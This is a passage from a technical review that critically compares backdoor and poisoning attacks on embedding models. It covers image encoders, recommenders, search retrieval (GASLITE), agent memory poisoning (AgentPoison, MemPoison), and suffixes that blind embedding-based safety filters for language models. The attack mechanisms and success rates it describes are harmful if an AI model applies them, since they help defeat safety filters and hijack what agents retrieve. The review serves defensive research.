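The comparison is partly controlled, since Chen and colleagues used the patch attack's triggers and, apart from longer training, its training settings. But Noisy Alignment changes both what surrounds the trigger and how often a triggered view is paired with a view of the target. More frequent pairing could raise the ASR even if the encoder never learned to suppress a host image. Either more frequent pairing or learned suppression could also explain the pair-choosing attack's high ASRs on ImageNet-100.

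On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stopped rising at around 200 host images, which provides a little more evidence. The encoder may need to see the trigger on a variety of hosts before it learns to ignore the hosts, though a more varied set could also help it learn the trigger itself.

An experiment with CLIP comes closer to isolating suppression, because the caption supplies the target whatever the picture shows. Chen and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 50,000 captioned images and used 250 poisoned images, which is 0.5% of the data, not the 0.05% they state. The attack success rate was 87.1% when the triggered pictures showed the target class and had matching captions. It rose to 100% when the pictures showed something unrelated but the captions still described the target class.

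Suppression would explain this result, but so would stronger learning of the trigger. If a picture of a dog has the caption "a photo of a dog", CLIP can match the two without using the trigger. If a picture of a panda has that caption, the trigger is the only useful clue, so training should strengthen the response to it more. A strong enough response could outweigh the panda's features in the embedding without removing them, and the attack success rate would be the same.

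Two other results make the 13-point gap less convincing. Chen and colleagues also put poisons designed for image-only training directly into CLIP's data. The simple patch poisons, which show the target class, had an ASR of 99.9%, and the Noisy Alignment poisons had 91.3%. The captions may have differed between the experiments, but an attack can succeed almost every time with pictures of the target class. In a separate test, a CLIP model trained from scratch had an ASR of 93.1% under Noisy Alignment, so the ASR can vary by several points between set-ups even when the attack is nominally the same.

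They also tested a defence that restricts random cropping. Requiring each crop to keep at least 80% of the image reduced the attack success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%, and removing random cropping reduced it to 0.9%. Large crops usually contain the trigger, the host and the target together, so the encoder can match two views without learning to associate the trigger alone with the target.

This is good evidence that the attack needs the trigger and target to appear in separate views of one image. It doesn't test collapse, because an attack that only strengthened the trigger would fail for the same reason. The defence also lowered the encoder's accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9% with large crops and to 36.1% without random cropping.

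### CTRL and the importance of augmentation

CTRL achieves high ASRs in some settings without using unrelated host images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* introduced it as an attack that adds a trigger to target-class images and relies on the trigger surviving augmentation. The proposed mechanism assumes that the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture,

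$$f(x \oplus t) = (1-w)f(x) + wf(t),$$

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. The similarity between two views, marked with and without a plus sign, is then

$$(1-w)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) + w^2 f(t)^{\top}f(t^+) + w(1-w)\big[f(x)^{\top}f(t^+) + f(t)^{\top}f(x^+)\big].$$

The last bracket compares the trigger in one view with the target-class image in the other. Training raises the whole sum, so it tends to move the trigger's embedding towards the target class. This argument doesn't assume that the embeddings lose dimensions or that triggered images from other classes cluster together.

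This model predicts that the host image still contributes to the embedding. Even if training makes $f(t)$ equal to the target direction $u$, a panda image with the trigger has the embedding $(1-w)f(\text{panda}) + wu$. The attack can succeed without compression if $wu$ outweighs the panda term, although real encoders are nonlinear and may remove more of the panda.

The original CTRL tests had ASRs of 85.3% with SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam on CIFAR-10. Other researchers could not reproduce these figures with their own training settings. One group was Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, who introduced a competing attack called BLTO. The disagreement was even greater on ImageNet-100:

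| Attack and training method | Original CTRL tests | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack, SimCLR | 10.2% | 6.2% | 33.9% |
| Patch attack, BYOL | 7.6% | 13.9% | 70.2% |
| Patch attack, SimSiam | 5.5% | 13.1% | 51.2% |
| CTRL, SimCLR | 20.4% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
| CTRL, BYOL | 37.9% | 43.2% | 4.7% |
| CTRL, SimSiam | 39.2% | 35.6% | 0.1% |

CTRL did better than the patch attack in every row of the first two columns and worse in every row of the third. The tests used different training settings, and the original CTRL tests also used ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Sun and colleagues attribute their lower CTRL results on CIFAR-10 to better training, which raised the encoder's accuracy on clean images from about 80% to 90%.

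Blurring explains much of the remaining variation in ASR. Chen and colleagues found that removing Gaussian blur from the augmentations raised CTRL's ASR against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 from 22.0% to 81.1%. Sun and colleagues found that adding blur to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100 lowered CTRL's ASR from 35.6% to 1.0%. A single augmentation can change the ASR by more than the gap between Noisy Alignment and the earlier attacks. Comparing how concentrated two sets of triggered embeddings are would also require checking how often each trigger survives augmentation.

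### BLTO and the pressure to spread out

Sun and colleagues argue that contrastive training hinders attackers by spreading embeddings out. Each poisoned image is a separate example, so the loss pushes it away from the others even though they share a trigger. Learning to keep these images apart may weaken the encoder's association between trigger and target.

BLTO tries to find a trigger that withstands this pressure. It alternates between simulating the victim's training on poisoned data and adjusting the trigger so that triggered images stay close to the target class. Sun and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of the training data gave attack success rates on CIFAR-10 of 91.3% with SimCLR, 94.8% with BYOL and 84.6% with SimSiam. On ImageNet-100, the rates were between 96.5% and 99.8%.

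They measured the embeddings while training SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs. Their first measure is a normalised similarity,

$$S_N = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(c_{\text{trigger}}, c_{\text{target}})}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathrm{sim}(c_{\text{trigger}}, c_k)}$$

where each *c* is the centre of a set of embeddings and *k* runs over the ten classes. BLTO had a higher normalised similarity than CTRL or the patch attack, and also a higher ASR. But this measure depends only on the centre of the triggered set, so it would be the same for a tight cluster and a diffuse one with the same centre.

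Sun and colleagues' second measure, the uniformity loss, does capture spread. It is high when embeddings lie close together, and on triggered images it was clearly higher for BLTO than for the other two attacks. They found similar patterns with BYOL and SimSiam. The uniformity loss gives more direct evidence than the normalised similarity does that successful attacks produce concentrated embeddings, but this is still a correlation across three attacks with very different triggers.

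An experiment that varies SimCLR's temperature is more useful because it keeps the attack the same. At a low temperature, the loss concentrates its repulsion on the most similar negatives. Suppose a triggered image's 100 negatives are one other triggered image, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 99 ordinary images, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1. The other triggered image receives 97% of the repulsion at a temperature of 0.1 but 3% at 0.8. If repulsion between triggered images weakens the attack, the ASR should rise with the temperature.

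It rose from 90.9% at a temperature of 0.1 to 91.3% at 0.2, 95.5% at 0.5 and 96.8% at 0.8. This assumes that Sun and colleagues accidentally swapped two tables in their appendix, which is very likely because the figures in the other table don't match their default run at 0.2. The increase fits their account, but the temperature also changes what the encoder learns about ordinary images, and they don't report how concentrated the triggered embeddings were at each temperature.

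Sun and colleagues also tested which parts of BLTO matter. Without the simulated training, the ASR fell from 91.3% to 72.0% with SimCLR and from 84.6% to 17.4% with SimSiam. Without trigger optimisation, the ASR was 12% to 13%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. The choice of trigger clearly matters, but these tests don't separate the effect of concentration from that of the other properties that make a trigger effective.

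### Does the trigger work on a clean model?

Poisoning may contribute less to BLTO's high ASRs than it appears to. Chen and colleagues report that BLTO's triggers contain so much of the target class's appearance that they produced ASRs of 80–90% on clean encoders. A clean encoder will embed an image with the features of a truck close to images of trucks. The concentration that Sun and colleagues observed could therefore have existed, at least partly, without a backdoor.

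The figure of 80–90% fits only CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues give BLTO's ASR both before and after normalising it by the clean encoder's ASR. If they did this by subtraction, the clean ASRs can be recovered from the difference:

| Dataset and method | Poisoned encoder | After normalisation | Implied clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 99.4% | 9.1% | 90.3% |
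| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 77.6% | 47.1% | 30.5% |

The implied clean attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet-100 ranges from about 9% to 31% across the four training methods, so poisoning accounts for most of BLTO's success on that dataset. BLTO's unadjusted ASR with BYOL was also higher than Noisy Alignment's 71.4%.

Subtraction limits the score when a trigger already works without poisoning. If the trigger alone works on 86% of images, poisoning can add at most 14 points, and BLTO gained 13.1 of them with MoCo v2. The normalised score on CIFAR-10 can therefore be low even when poisoning affects most of the images that the trigger alone failed to move, which makes CIFAR-10 a poor dataset for testing the effect of poisoning with these triggers.

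By contrast, Sun and colleagues report ASRs of about 10% for their clean encoders on CIFAR-10. Trucks make up 10% of the test set, so a classifier that ignored the trigger would produce about the same ASR. They don't state which trigger they used. If it was BLTO's, the two groups' results conflict. If they used another trigger, or none, the check doesn't show what BLTO's trigger can do by itself.

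For comparison, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* tests whether the trigger works without poisoning. The attack targets models that sort unlabelled images into groups. The attacker associates different triggers with different classes, then swaps them at test time to try to make the groups wrong, rather than sending every triggered image to one class. On a clean model, adding triggers reduced clustering accuracy on ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of photographs, only from 89.5% to 89.0%. After 10% poisoning, accuracy was 88.4% on clean images and 73.3% on triggered ones. After 20% poisoning, it was 90.2% on clean images and 58.4% on triggered ones.

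The other experiments vary the trigger and the number of attacked classes, not how concentrated the embeddings are. Poisoning several classes reduced accuracy on triggered images to 73.3%, compared with 80.5% for one class. A trigger of 50 × 50 pixels did more damage than one of 40 × 40 or 60 × 60, which suggests that a trigger can be too large as well as too small. The researchers plot the embeddings only in two dimensions, so the results support an association between triggers and clusters but don't show that tighter clusters make the attack stronger.

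### Why attacks can weaken late in training

Chen and colleagues tracked CorruptEncoder's ASR during training on ImageNet-100. With both MoCo v2 and BYOL, it reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. In their main comparison, which uses the final encoder, the ASR was 55.1% with MoCo v2 and 20.4% with BYOL. CTRL's ASR showed a similar decline on CIFAR-10.

They conjecture that the pressure to spread embeddings uniformly becomes more important late in training and weakens the association between the trigger and the target. This would match Sun and colleagues' argument. If the conjecture is correct, ordinary contrastive training would also counteract the concentration of triggered inputs' embeddings once the encoder has learned to match views.

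The decline has other plausible explanations. An encoder might keep the trigger's contribution unchanged but learn to recognise pandas better, so that the host outweighs the trigger more often. BYOL also poses a problem for the simplest version of the conjecture, because its loss has no term that pushes different images apart. Sun and colleagues attribute a spreading effect in SimSiam to the way it blocks some gradients. A similar effect may occur in BYOL, but it would have to arise indirectly.

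Measuring the projection onto *u* and the total variance of triggered embeddings at each checkpoint would help explain why the ASR fell. If uniformity were responsible, the triggered embeddings should spread out as the ASR fell. If better recognition of the host images were responsible, the embeddings should move back towards the classes of those images. That movement would also increase the variance, so variance alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

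The decline also affects the comparison between attacks. Early in BYOL training, CorruptEncoder's ASR was similar to the 71.4% that Noisy Alignment had at the end. Some of the 51-point gap between their final ASRs may therefore come from how well each attack's effect lasts through long training, rather than how well the attack first creates the association.

### When attackers benefit from spread

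Attackers sometimes want to spread embeddings out instead. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, study systems that embed each user and item and recommend items whose embeddings have a high inner product with the user's. Their attacker poisons the data without a backdoor trigger, by creating fake users whose activity makes a chosen item appear in more real users' recommendations.

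An ordinary recommender moves users' embeddings towards those of items they have chosen. Many users choose popular items, so their embeddings gather around those items and end up far from unpopular ones. Suppose the embeddings of 100 users all point in nearly the same direction as a popular film's. An obscure film whose embedding is at right angles to theirs will appear in almost nobody's list. If the users' embeddings instead point in many directions, some will already be close to the obscure film's, making the film easier for an attacker to promote.

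Adding a contrastive loss to the recommender has this spreading effect. Wang and colleagues found that even an attack using randomly chosen interactions promoted target items more successfully in contrastive recommenders. They measured the hit ratio, which is how often target items appear in users' top 50 recommendations. On Epinions, a collection of product reviews, the hit ratio was 0.0042 for LightGCN, which has no contrastive loss, and 0.0082 to 0.0161 for four contrastive versions.

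They link the spread to a flatter spectrum, in which the singular values of the embedding matrix are more nearly equal. Their mathematical argument uses an upper bound on the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cl}} < N\log N + N s_{\max} - \sum_i s_i$$

Here *N* is the number of users and items. Each $s_i$ is the product of the *i*-th singular values for two augmented versions of the embeddings, and $s_{\max}$ is the largest of these products. The bound falls as $s_{\max}$ shrinks and the sum of the $s_i$ grows, which favours equal values. But reducing an upper bound doesn't necessarily reduce the loss, and this bound is too loose to support the conclusion. When users and items outnumber the embedding's dimensions, the bound is never below $N\log N$, the loss when every embedding is identical, so it can't rule out complete collapse.

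The conclusion is still plausible, because InfoNCE is lowest when different embeddings are equally far apart. Wang and colleagues also plotted the singular values for two datasets and found flatter spectra in the contrastive recommenders than in LightGCN.

Their attack, CLeaR, has two objectives. One flattens the spectrum, and the other raises the target items' scores above those of the last items on each user's list. They tested the objectives separately, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, and averaged ten runs. The hit ratios on Epinions for the four contrastive recommenders were:

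| Attacker's objective | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Flatten the spectrum | 0.0158 | 0.0168 | 0.0094 | 0.0245 |
| Raise the target items' scores | 0.0359 | 0.0219 | 0.0303 | 0.0301 |
| Both | 0.0556 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 | 0.0470 |

Adding the spectral objective to the ranking objective increased the hit ratio by between 13% and 89%, and by between 30% and 98% on DouBan, another review dataset. This test is better controlled than the comparisons between image attacks, because the ranking objective is the same with and without the spectral one.

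The figures don't consistently support Wang and colleagues' description of the two objectives as synergistic. On Epinions, the hit ratio with both objectives together was higher than the sum of the hit ratios with each alone for SSL4Rec and SGL, but lower for the other two models. CLeaR's advantage over earlier attacks was also sometimes small. With XSimGCL on Epinions, its hit ratio was 0.0470, compared with 0.0458 for the best earlier attack. For SimGCL on DouBan, the researchers report CLeaR's result as 0.0159 in one table and 0.0099 in another. The best earlier attack had 0.0119, so CLeaR did better only if the higher figure is correct.

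These results are consistent with the idea that backdoor attackers gain from concentration, because the two kinds of attacker want different embeddings to move. A recommender attacker wants one item's embedding to be close to those of many ordinary users, and benefits when the users' embeddings spread out. A backdoor attacker wants the embeddings of many triggered images to be close to one class, and doesn't need the embeddings of ordinary images to move.

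## Attacks on embedding models that are already trained

An attacker who has access only to a trained encoder may be able to exploit its collapse or anisotropy by choosing some of the inputs, but can't cause either. Most research on this concerns text.

A search system embeds every passage in its collection once and stores the vectors. When a user enters a query, the system embeds it and returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity or dot product with the query's embedding. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system adds those passages to a language model's prompt. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, can use the same mechanism as a memory by saving notes from past conversations and retrieving the ones closest to the current request. In each case, the attacker tries to insert a text into the collection that the system will retrieve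 for chosen queries.

### Why a narrow cone could help an attacker

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, studied attackers who add passages to a search collection. Each passage starts with a statement the attacker wants people to see and ends with text chosen to raise its rank. Their attack, GASLITE, assumes that the attacker knows the encoder *f* and has a sample *Q* of likely queries, but hasn't seen the collection. The attacker looks for a passage *p* that maximises

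$$\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f(q)\Big)^{\top} f(p)$$

If all embeddings have length one, *f(p)* has the highest average cosine with the query embeddings when it points in the direction of their mean, which was also the best direction for the alignment loss. The highest average cosine any passage can reach is the length of that mean, which is about √*c* when the queries have an average cosine of *c* with one another.

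This limit is higher in a narrow cone, but that alone doesn't help the attacker, because competing passages also score higher. Suppose each embedding has a part shared by every text and an individual part at right angles to it. If the individual parts of a query and a passage have a cosine of ρ, the full embeddings have a cosine of $c + (1-c)\rho$. The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so ordinary passages stay in the same order.

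A crafted passage can break this pattern by having almost no individual part. Its cosine with every query is then √*c*, and it outranks every ordinary passage for which

$$\rho < \frac{\sqrt{c}}{1+\sqrt{c}}$$

The right-hand side is 0.45 for a narrow cone (*c* = 0.69) and 0.12 for a nearly isotropic space (*c* = 0.02). In this simplified model, one central passage can outrank moderately relevant passages in the narrow cone, but only those with little connection to the query in the nearly isotropic space. Highly relevant passages still outrank it in both cases, so the attacker does better by aiming for the mean of queries on one topic, because those queries are more alike.

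### GASLITE's comparison of nine retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. For each of eight topics, such as Harry Potter and mortgages, they gave the attacker half of the queries and tested on the other half. The percentages below are the shares of test queries for which an attacker's passage reached the top ten. The last column, from a separate test, gives the average cosine between an unrelated statement and a query, a rough indicator of anisotropy.

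| Encoder | Similarity measure | One passage added | Ten passages added | Cosine of unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 0.17 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 0.69 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 0.40 |
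| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.02 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.00 |

All nine models are vulnerable to some extent to an attack that adds ten passages, about 0.0001% of the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. With one added passage, the average success rate was 63% for the four dot-product models and 26% for the five cosine models. But without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average falls to 27%, so the difference comes almost entirely from one model family.

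Contriever's weakness seems to come mainly from the length of its embeddings. A dot product grows with length, so a passage with a very long embedding can score highly for any query whose embedding points in roughly the same direction. In one example with Contriever-MS, a query's dot product with itself was 2.36, the best genuine passage scored 1.97 and the attacker's passage scored 4.29. With cosine similarity, no passage can score higher than the query does with itself.

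Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a defence that removes every passage whose embedding is longer than any genuine one. When they adapted the attack to keep its embeddings short, ten passages succeeded against Contriever-MS on only 9.6% of queries. They expect better tuning to raise this figure, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the original attack would have been much less successful if it had relied on direction alone.

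ANCE is a dot-product model too, but it ends with a normalisation layer, which probably keeps its embeddings similar in length. The dot product averaged 698 between a query and an unrelated statement, and 719 between a query and a passage crafted to match it. If the lengths are nearly equal, unrelated texts have a cosine of around 0.97, which would make ANCE more anisotropic than E5. But a single crafted passage succeeded less often against ANCE than against E5.

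Ben-Tov and Sharif report that anisotropy correlates with vulnerability among the cosine models, but they don't give a coefficient and leave the question of cause to later work. The rank correlation between the last column of the table and single-passage success is 0.70. With only five models, a random ordering would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. Arctic is the main exception, with the highest success rate but only the third-highest cosine.

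The models differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. MiniLM and aMPNet, the two most isotropic and most robust, belong to the same series of general-purpose sentence encoders, so their shared training may be responsible for both. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 dimensions, while those of the other eight models have 768. The two MPNet models use the same type of network, and the dot-product version was more vulnerable, but they differ in training data and in how they combine word vectors into one embedding.

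Training data can affect how vulnerable a model is even when the architecture stays the same. In a harder test, the attacker added 100 passages and targeted queries on all topics. The success rate was 93.6% for Contriever, the only one of the nine models not trained on MS MARCO, and 53.9% for Contriever-MS, the version trained on it. For the other seven models it was between 0.5% and 18.6%, which fits the idea that a single direction cannot match many unrelated topics.

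Retrieving a crafted passage also doesn't always change the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten crafted passages disparaging Harry Potter into the text of the seven novels and connected a chatbot to it. The chatbot's search retrieved at least one of these passages for 65% of 20 questions, but only 35% of the answers were negative about him.

### MemPoison's comparison of eight models

*MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026), a later comparison, also found a link with anisotropy. It studied an attack in which the attacker plants a note in an agent's memory and retrieves it later with a trigger phrase. Wang, Chen and Yang measured anisotropy in eight embedding models by computing the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts from a set of chat histories. ANCE, E5 and Arctic had unexpectedly high similarities, while MiniLM and aMPNet had low ones.

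They then plotted anisotropy against the share of triggered queries that returned the poisoned note first. They describe a "positive trend" but, like Ben-Tov and Sharif, give no coefficient. The plot covers only retrieval, not the full attack, and it uses triggers optimised on one embedding model and tested on another. A high share could therefore mean that the second model is easy to attack or that it resembles the first.

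This confirmation is only partly independent, because seven of the eight models also appear in GASLITE's comparison. But it suggests that the last column of the earlier table understates Arctic's anisotropy. Queries and statements may occupy different parts of Arctic's space, so the cosine between a query and a statement can be low even when the cosine between two random chat texts is high. If Arctic were ranked near the top for anisotropy, the five cosine models would fit the anisotropy explanation much better. The evidence is still weak, because the relation depends so much on one model and on the choice of texts.

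Both studies measure anisotropy, which can occur without any loss of dimensions, so they don't show whether encoders that have lost dimensions are easier to attack.

In recommender systems, by contrast, attackers benefited when users' embeddings spread out, probably because the promoted item's embedding starts far from those of most users. A search attacker, however, can write a passage whose embedding is already near the center of the other embeddings.

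### Suffixes that make any text look similar

Comparing models leaves many differences uncontrolled, but a defender can change the geometry of a single model and test whether an attack still works. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a safety filter. The filter embeds a user's request or a language model's answer, and a small classifier decides whether the text is harmful.

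They found that text embeddings have a large common mean, and that adding certain suffixes, which they call "universal magic words", to almost any text moves its embedding towards that mean. The table gives the average cosine between texts before and after adding the best single-token suffix to one of them. The cosine after adding the suffix can be at most the square root of the cosine before, for the same reason as in the search attack.

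| Model | Without suffix | With suffix | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Two models with similar anisotropy can respond very differently to the suffix. It covered about 60% of the distance to the limit in sentence-t5-base but only about 15% in e5-base-v2. A common mean gives the attacker a useful direction, but the attack also needs words that move a text's embedding in that direction. Liang and colleagues conjecture that these words are rare tokens whose internal vectors were seldom updated during training.

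They also prove that if a suffix makes every text similar to every other text, with a cosine of at least some value close to 1, then any text with that suffix must lie close to the mean direction. For a minimum cosine of 0.9, their formula guarantees a cosine of at least 0.87 with the mean direction.

A shorter argument shows that the triggered text's cosine with the mean direction is at least 0.9. Its average cosine with all texts is at least 0.9, and this average equals its cosine with the mean direction multiplied by the length of the mean, which is at most 1. The proposition thus indicates that an effective suffix would have to move texts close to the mean direction, but it assumes that such a suffix exists. The strong form of that assumption, a minimum cosine of 0.95, fails for all five models in the table. It would require ordinary texts to have an average cosine of at least 0.90 with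 one another, and the highest average among the models is 0.81.

Weaker suffixes can still defeat a filter. Liang and colleagues measured filter performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the filter gives a random harmful text a higher harm score than a random harmless one. On sentence-t5-base, the suffixes reduced the AUC to around 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

They then tested suffixes, including some found on other models, on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a larger embedding model. The AUC of a logistic regression classifier fell from 0.86 to 0.59–0.81 on user requests, depending on the suffix, and from 0.82 to 0.23–0.53 on the language model's answers. The lowest values mean the filter usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Filters based on two other large models were more robust. Their AUCs fell from 0.94–0.97 to 0.63–0.91.

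The best evidence that the common mean contributes to the weakness comes from removing it. Liang and colleagues replaced each embedding $z$ with

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z\rVert}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average embedding of a large set of texts. On sentence-t5-base, this restored most of the AUC that the suffixes had removed, and it also improved the filter's performance on ordinary text. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gave little protection, perhaps because ordinary texts vary so little along the mean direction that the division magnifies the suffix's effect.

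However, the attackers had chosen their suffixes before the correction was applied. An attacker who knew about the correction could search for new suffixes, and the test didn't measure how well those would work.

The direction of the movement also matters. Suffixes that moved texts away from the mean didn't lower the AUC on sentence-t5-base, although they moved texts only about half as far as suffixes that moved them towards it. An attacker can exploit the common mean but doesn't always need to, because suffixes that instead pushed a text away from its own paraphrases also damaged the filters.

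### Hubs and the empty centre

High-dimensional data tends to contain hubs, which are vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. This tendency is called hubness. A passage whose embedding is at the mean of many query embeddings is an artificial hub. An attacker who can write vectors directly into a database can insert a hub without finding a text that has the right embedding.

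*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Black-Hole attack, in which an attacker inserts vectors near the centre of the stored ones and attaches harmful content to them. The attacker might have write access to the database or publish a ready-made dataset in which the vectors no longer match their texts. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

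The centre is useful to an attacker because a vector placed there is closer to a query than almost every unrelated text is. Suppose a query and a stored vector both lie at distance *R* from the centre, and their directions from it have a cosine of ρ. The squared distance between them is $2R^2(1-\rho)$, and the squared distance from the query to the centre is $R^2$, so a vector at the centre is closer to the query whenever ρ is below 0.5. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so ρ is close to 0 for almost every unrelated text.

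The same geometry keeps genuine vectors away from the centre. Li and colleagues found almost none near the centre of the whole database or of individual clusters, so the attacker's vectors have little competition there.

This argument doesn't require the embeddings to form a narrow cone. With Euclidean distance, the centre is close to everything even if the embeddings point equally in all directions. With cosine similarity, only the direction of the inserted vector matters, so the earlier formula applies and the limit on ρ rises from 0 in an isotropic space towards 0.5 in a very narrow cone. Hubness and anisotropy are therefore related, but an attacker can use one without much of the other.

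When the inserted vectors made up about 1% of the database, they filled about 30% of the top-ten results if the attacker placed them at one overall centre, and about 80% if the attacker placed them at the centres of separate clusters. A cluster centre is closer than the overall centre to queries on its topic, so it can also rank above genuine passages on that topic. Li and colleagues report success on up to 94.4% of queries.

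A share of 1% is about 10,000 times the share GASLITE used when it added ten passages to MS MARCO. GASLITE requires sample queries on a topic and produces real text, whereas the Black-Hole attacker can ignore the topic but must control the stored vectors. Recomputing each embedding from its text would remove the inserted vector unless the attacker had found a text that the encoder maps to the same place.

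Li and colleagues also tried to reduce hubness, but this either made search much less accurate or gave only limited protection. One likely reason is that correction methods usually lower the scores of vectors that are close to many others. A strong correction also penalises useful general passages, while a mild one may miss vectors at cluster centres, because each attracts only queries on one topic. Detecting and removing suspicious vectors worked against some versions of the attack but not others.

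### Triggers that create their own cluster

A hub is easier to notice because it appears in the results for ordinary queries. Other attackers store a text designed to appear only when the query contains a trigger. These attacks resemble backdoors, but the hidden behaviour comes from an entry in the collection rather than from changes to the encoder's weights.

AgentPoison (2024) introduced such an attack on language-model agents. The attacker puts the same trigger in a stored text (the poisoned entry) and in later queries. As Ben-Tov and Sharif describe it, the trigger moves both into an empty part of the embedding space. The uniqueness term in the attack's objective keeps triggered queries far from ordinary ones, because ordinary entries nearby would compete with the poisoned one. The compactness term keeps triggered queries close together, because they could otherwise end up far from the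 poisoned entry as well as from ordinary text.

MemPoison keeps both aims and adapts them to agents that rewrite conversations before saving them. For a batch of *B* texts $x_i$ and a trigger *t*, its two geometric terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert f(x_i \oplus t) - \mu_t\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{iso}} = \frac{1}{BN}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert f(x_i \oplus t) - c_n\rVert\big)$$

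Here $\mu_t$ is the mean of the triggered embeddings, $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary texts, and δ is the distance the attacker wants to keep from them. The first term equals the total variance of the triggered embeddings.

The alignment loss in the earlier backdoor attacks also concentrated triggered embeddings, but only by pulling them towards a chosen class. MemPoison's first term directly requires them to concentrate, and the cluster can form anywhere that satisfies the second term. MemPoison also changes the trigger rather than *f*, so ordinary texts keep the same embeddings.

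Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing one term at a time. The agents used Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and saves them in rewritten form. The table gives the share of triggered queries that returned the poisoned note first.

| Objective | Personal assistant | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| Without concentration | 56% | 30% | 24% |
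| Without isolation | 78% | 63% | 33% |
| Without resemblance to a name | 72% | 40% | 65% |

The term in the last row makes the trigger look like a name, because memory systems tend to preserve names when they rewrite text.

This is better evidence than the poisoning experiments that concentration helps an attacker, because the rest of the objective stays the same. Without the concentration term, the agents still stored the trigger and the harmful content together in at least 93% of attempts, so the drop occurred during retrieval. The full attack success rate also fell, from 91–95% to 21–54%. Wang and colleagues don't report how spread out the triggered embeddings became or how much results vary between triggers, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

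Concentration also matters more directly here than in an image classifier. A triggered query has to be closer to one particular note than to thousands of others, whereas a triggered image only has to fall on the target's side of a boundary. The note also contains the trigger, so giving all triggered texts similar embeddings brings the query close to the note.

Without the isolation term, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, probably because ordinary queries sometimes retrieved the poisoned note. This makes the researchers' suggested explanation for the link with anisotropy less convincing. They argue that narrow cones are prone to hubs, which makes compact triggered clusters easier to create, but a hub is close to many ordinary texts and the isolation term pushes triggered texts away from them. An anisotropic model might still be vulnerable because a narrow cone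 leaves much of the space outside it empty, though the experiments don't test this.

The attack also doesn't need a strongly anisotropic encoder. Wang and colleagues compared 2,000 ordinary texts with their triggered versions in MiniLM, one of the most isotropic of their eight models. The triggered texts had consistently high cosine similarity to one another, and they were less similar to ordinary texts than ordinary texts were to each other. A suitable trigger can therefore concentrate the embeddings of triggered texts even in an encoder that nobody has tampered with.

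A tight cluster doesn't help the attacker if the memory system separates the trigger from the harmful content. When Wang and colleagues placed the optimised trigger next to that content instead of joining the two in a coherent statement, the attack never succeeded with the memory system Mem0. AgentPoison succeeded 43% to 72% of the time when the agent stored text word for word, but at most 2% of the time with Mem0. The comparison puts AgentPoison at a disadvantage because it was designed for attackers who can write to the database directly.

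The language model that manages the memory can matter just as much. In a test on Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, MemPoison succeeded every time with three language models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the poisoned note in only 20% of attempts. When a separate system wrote the memory and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from it, the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

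## Measurements on backdoored models and what detectors can see

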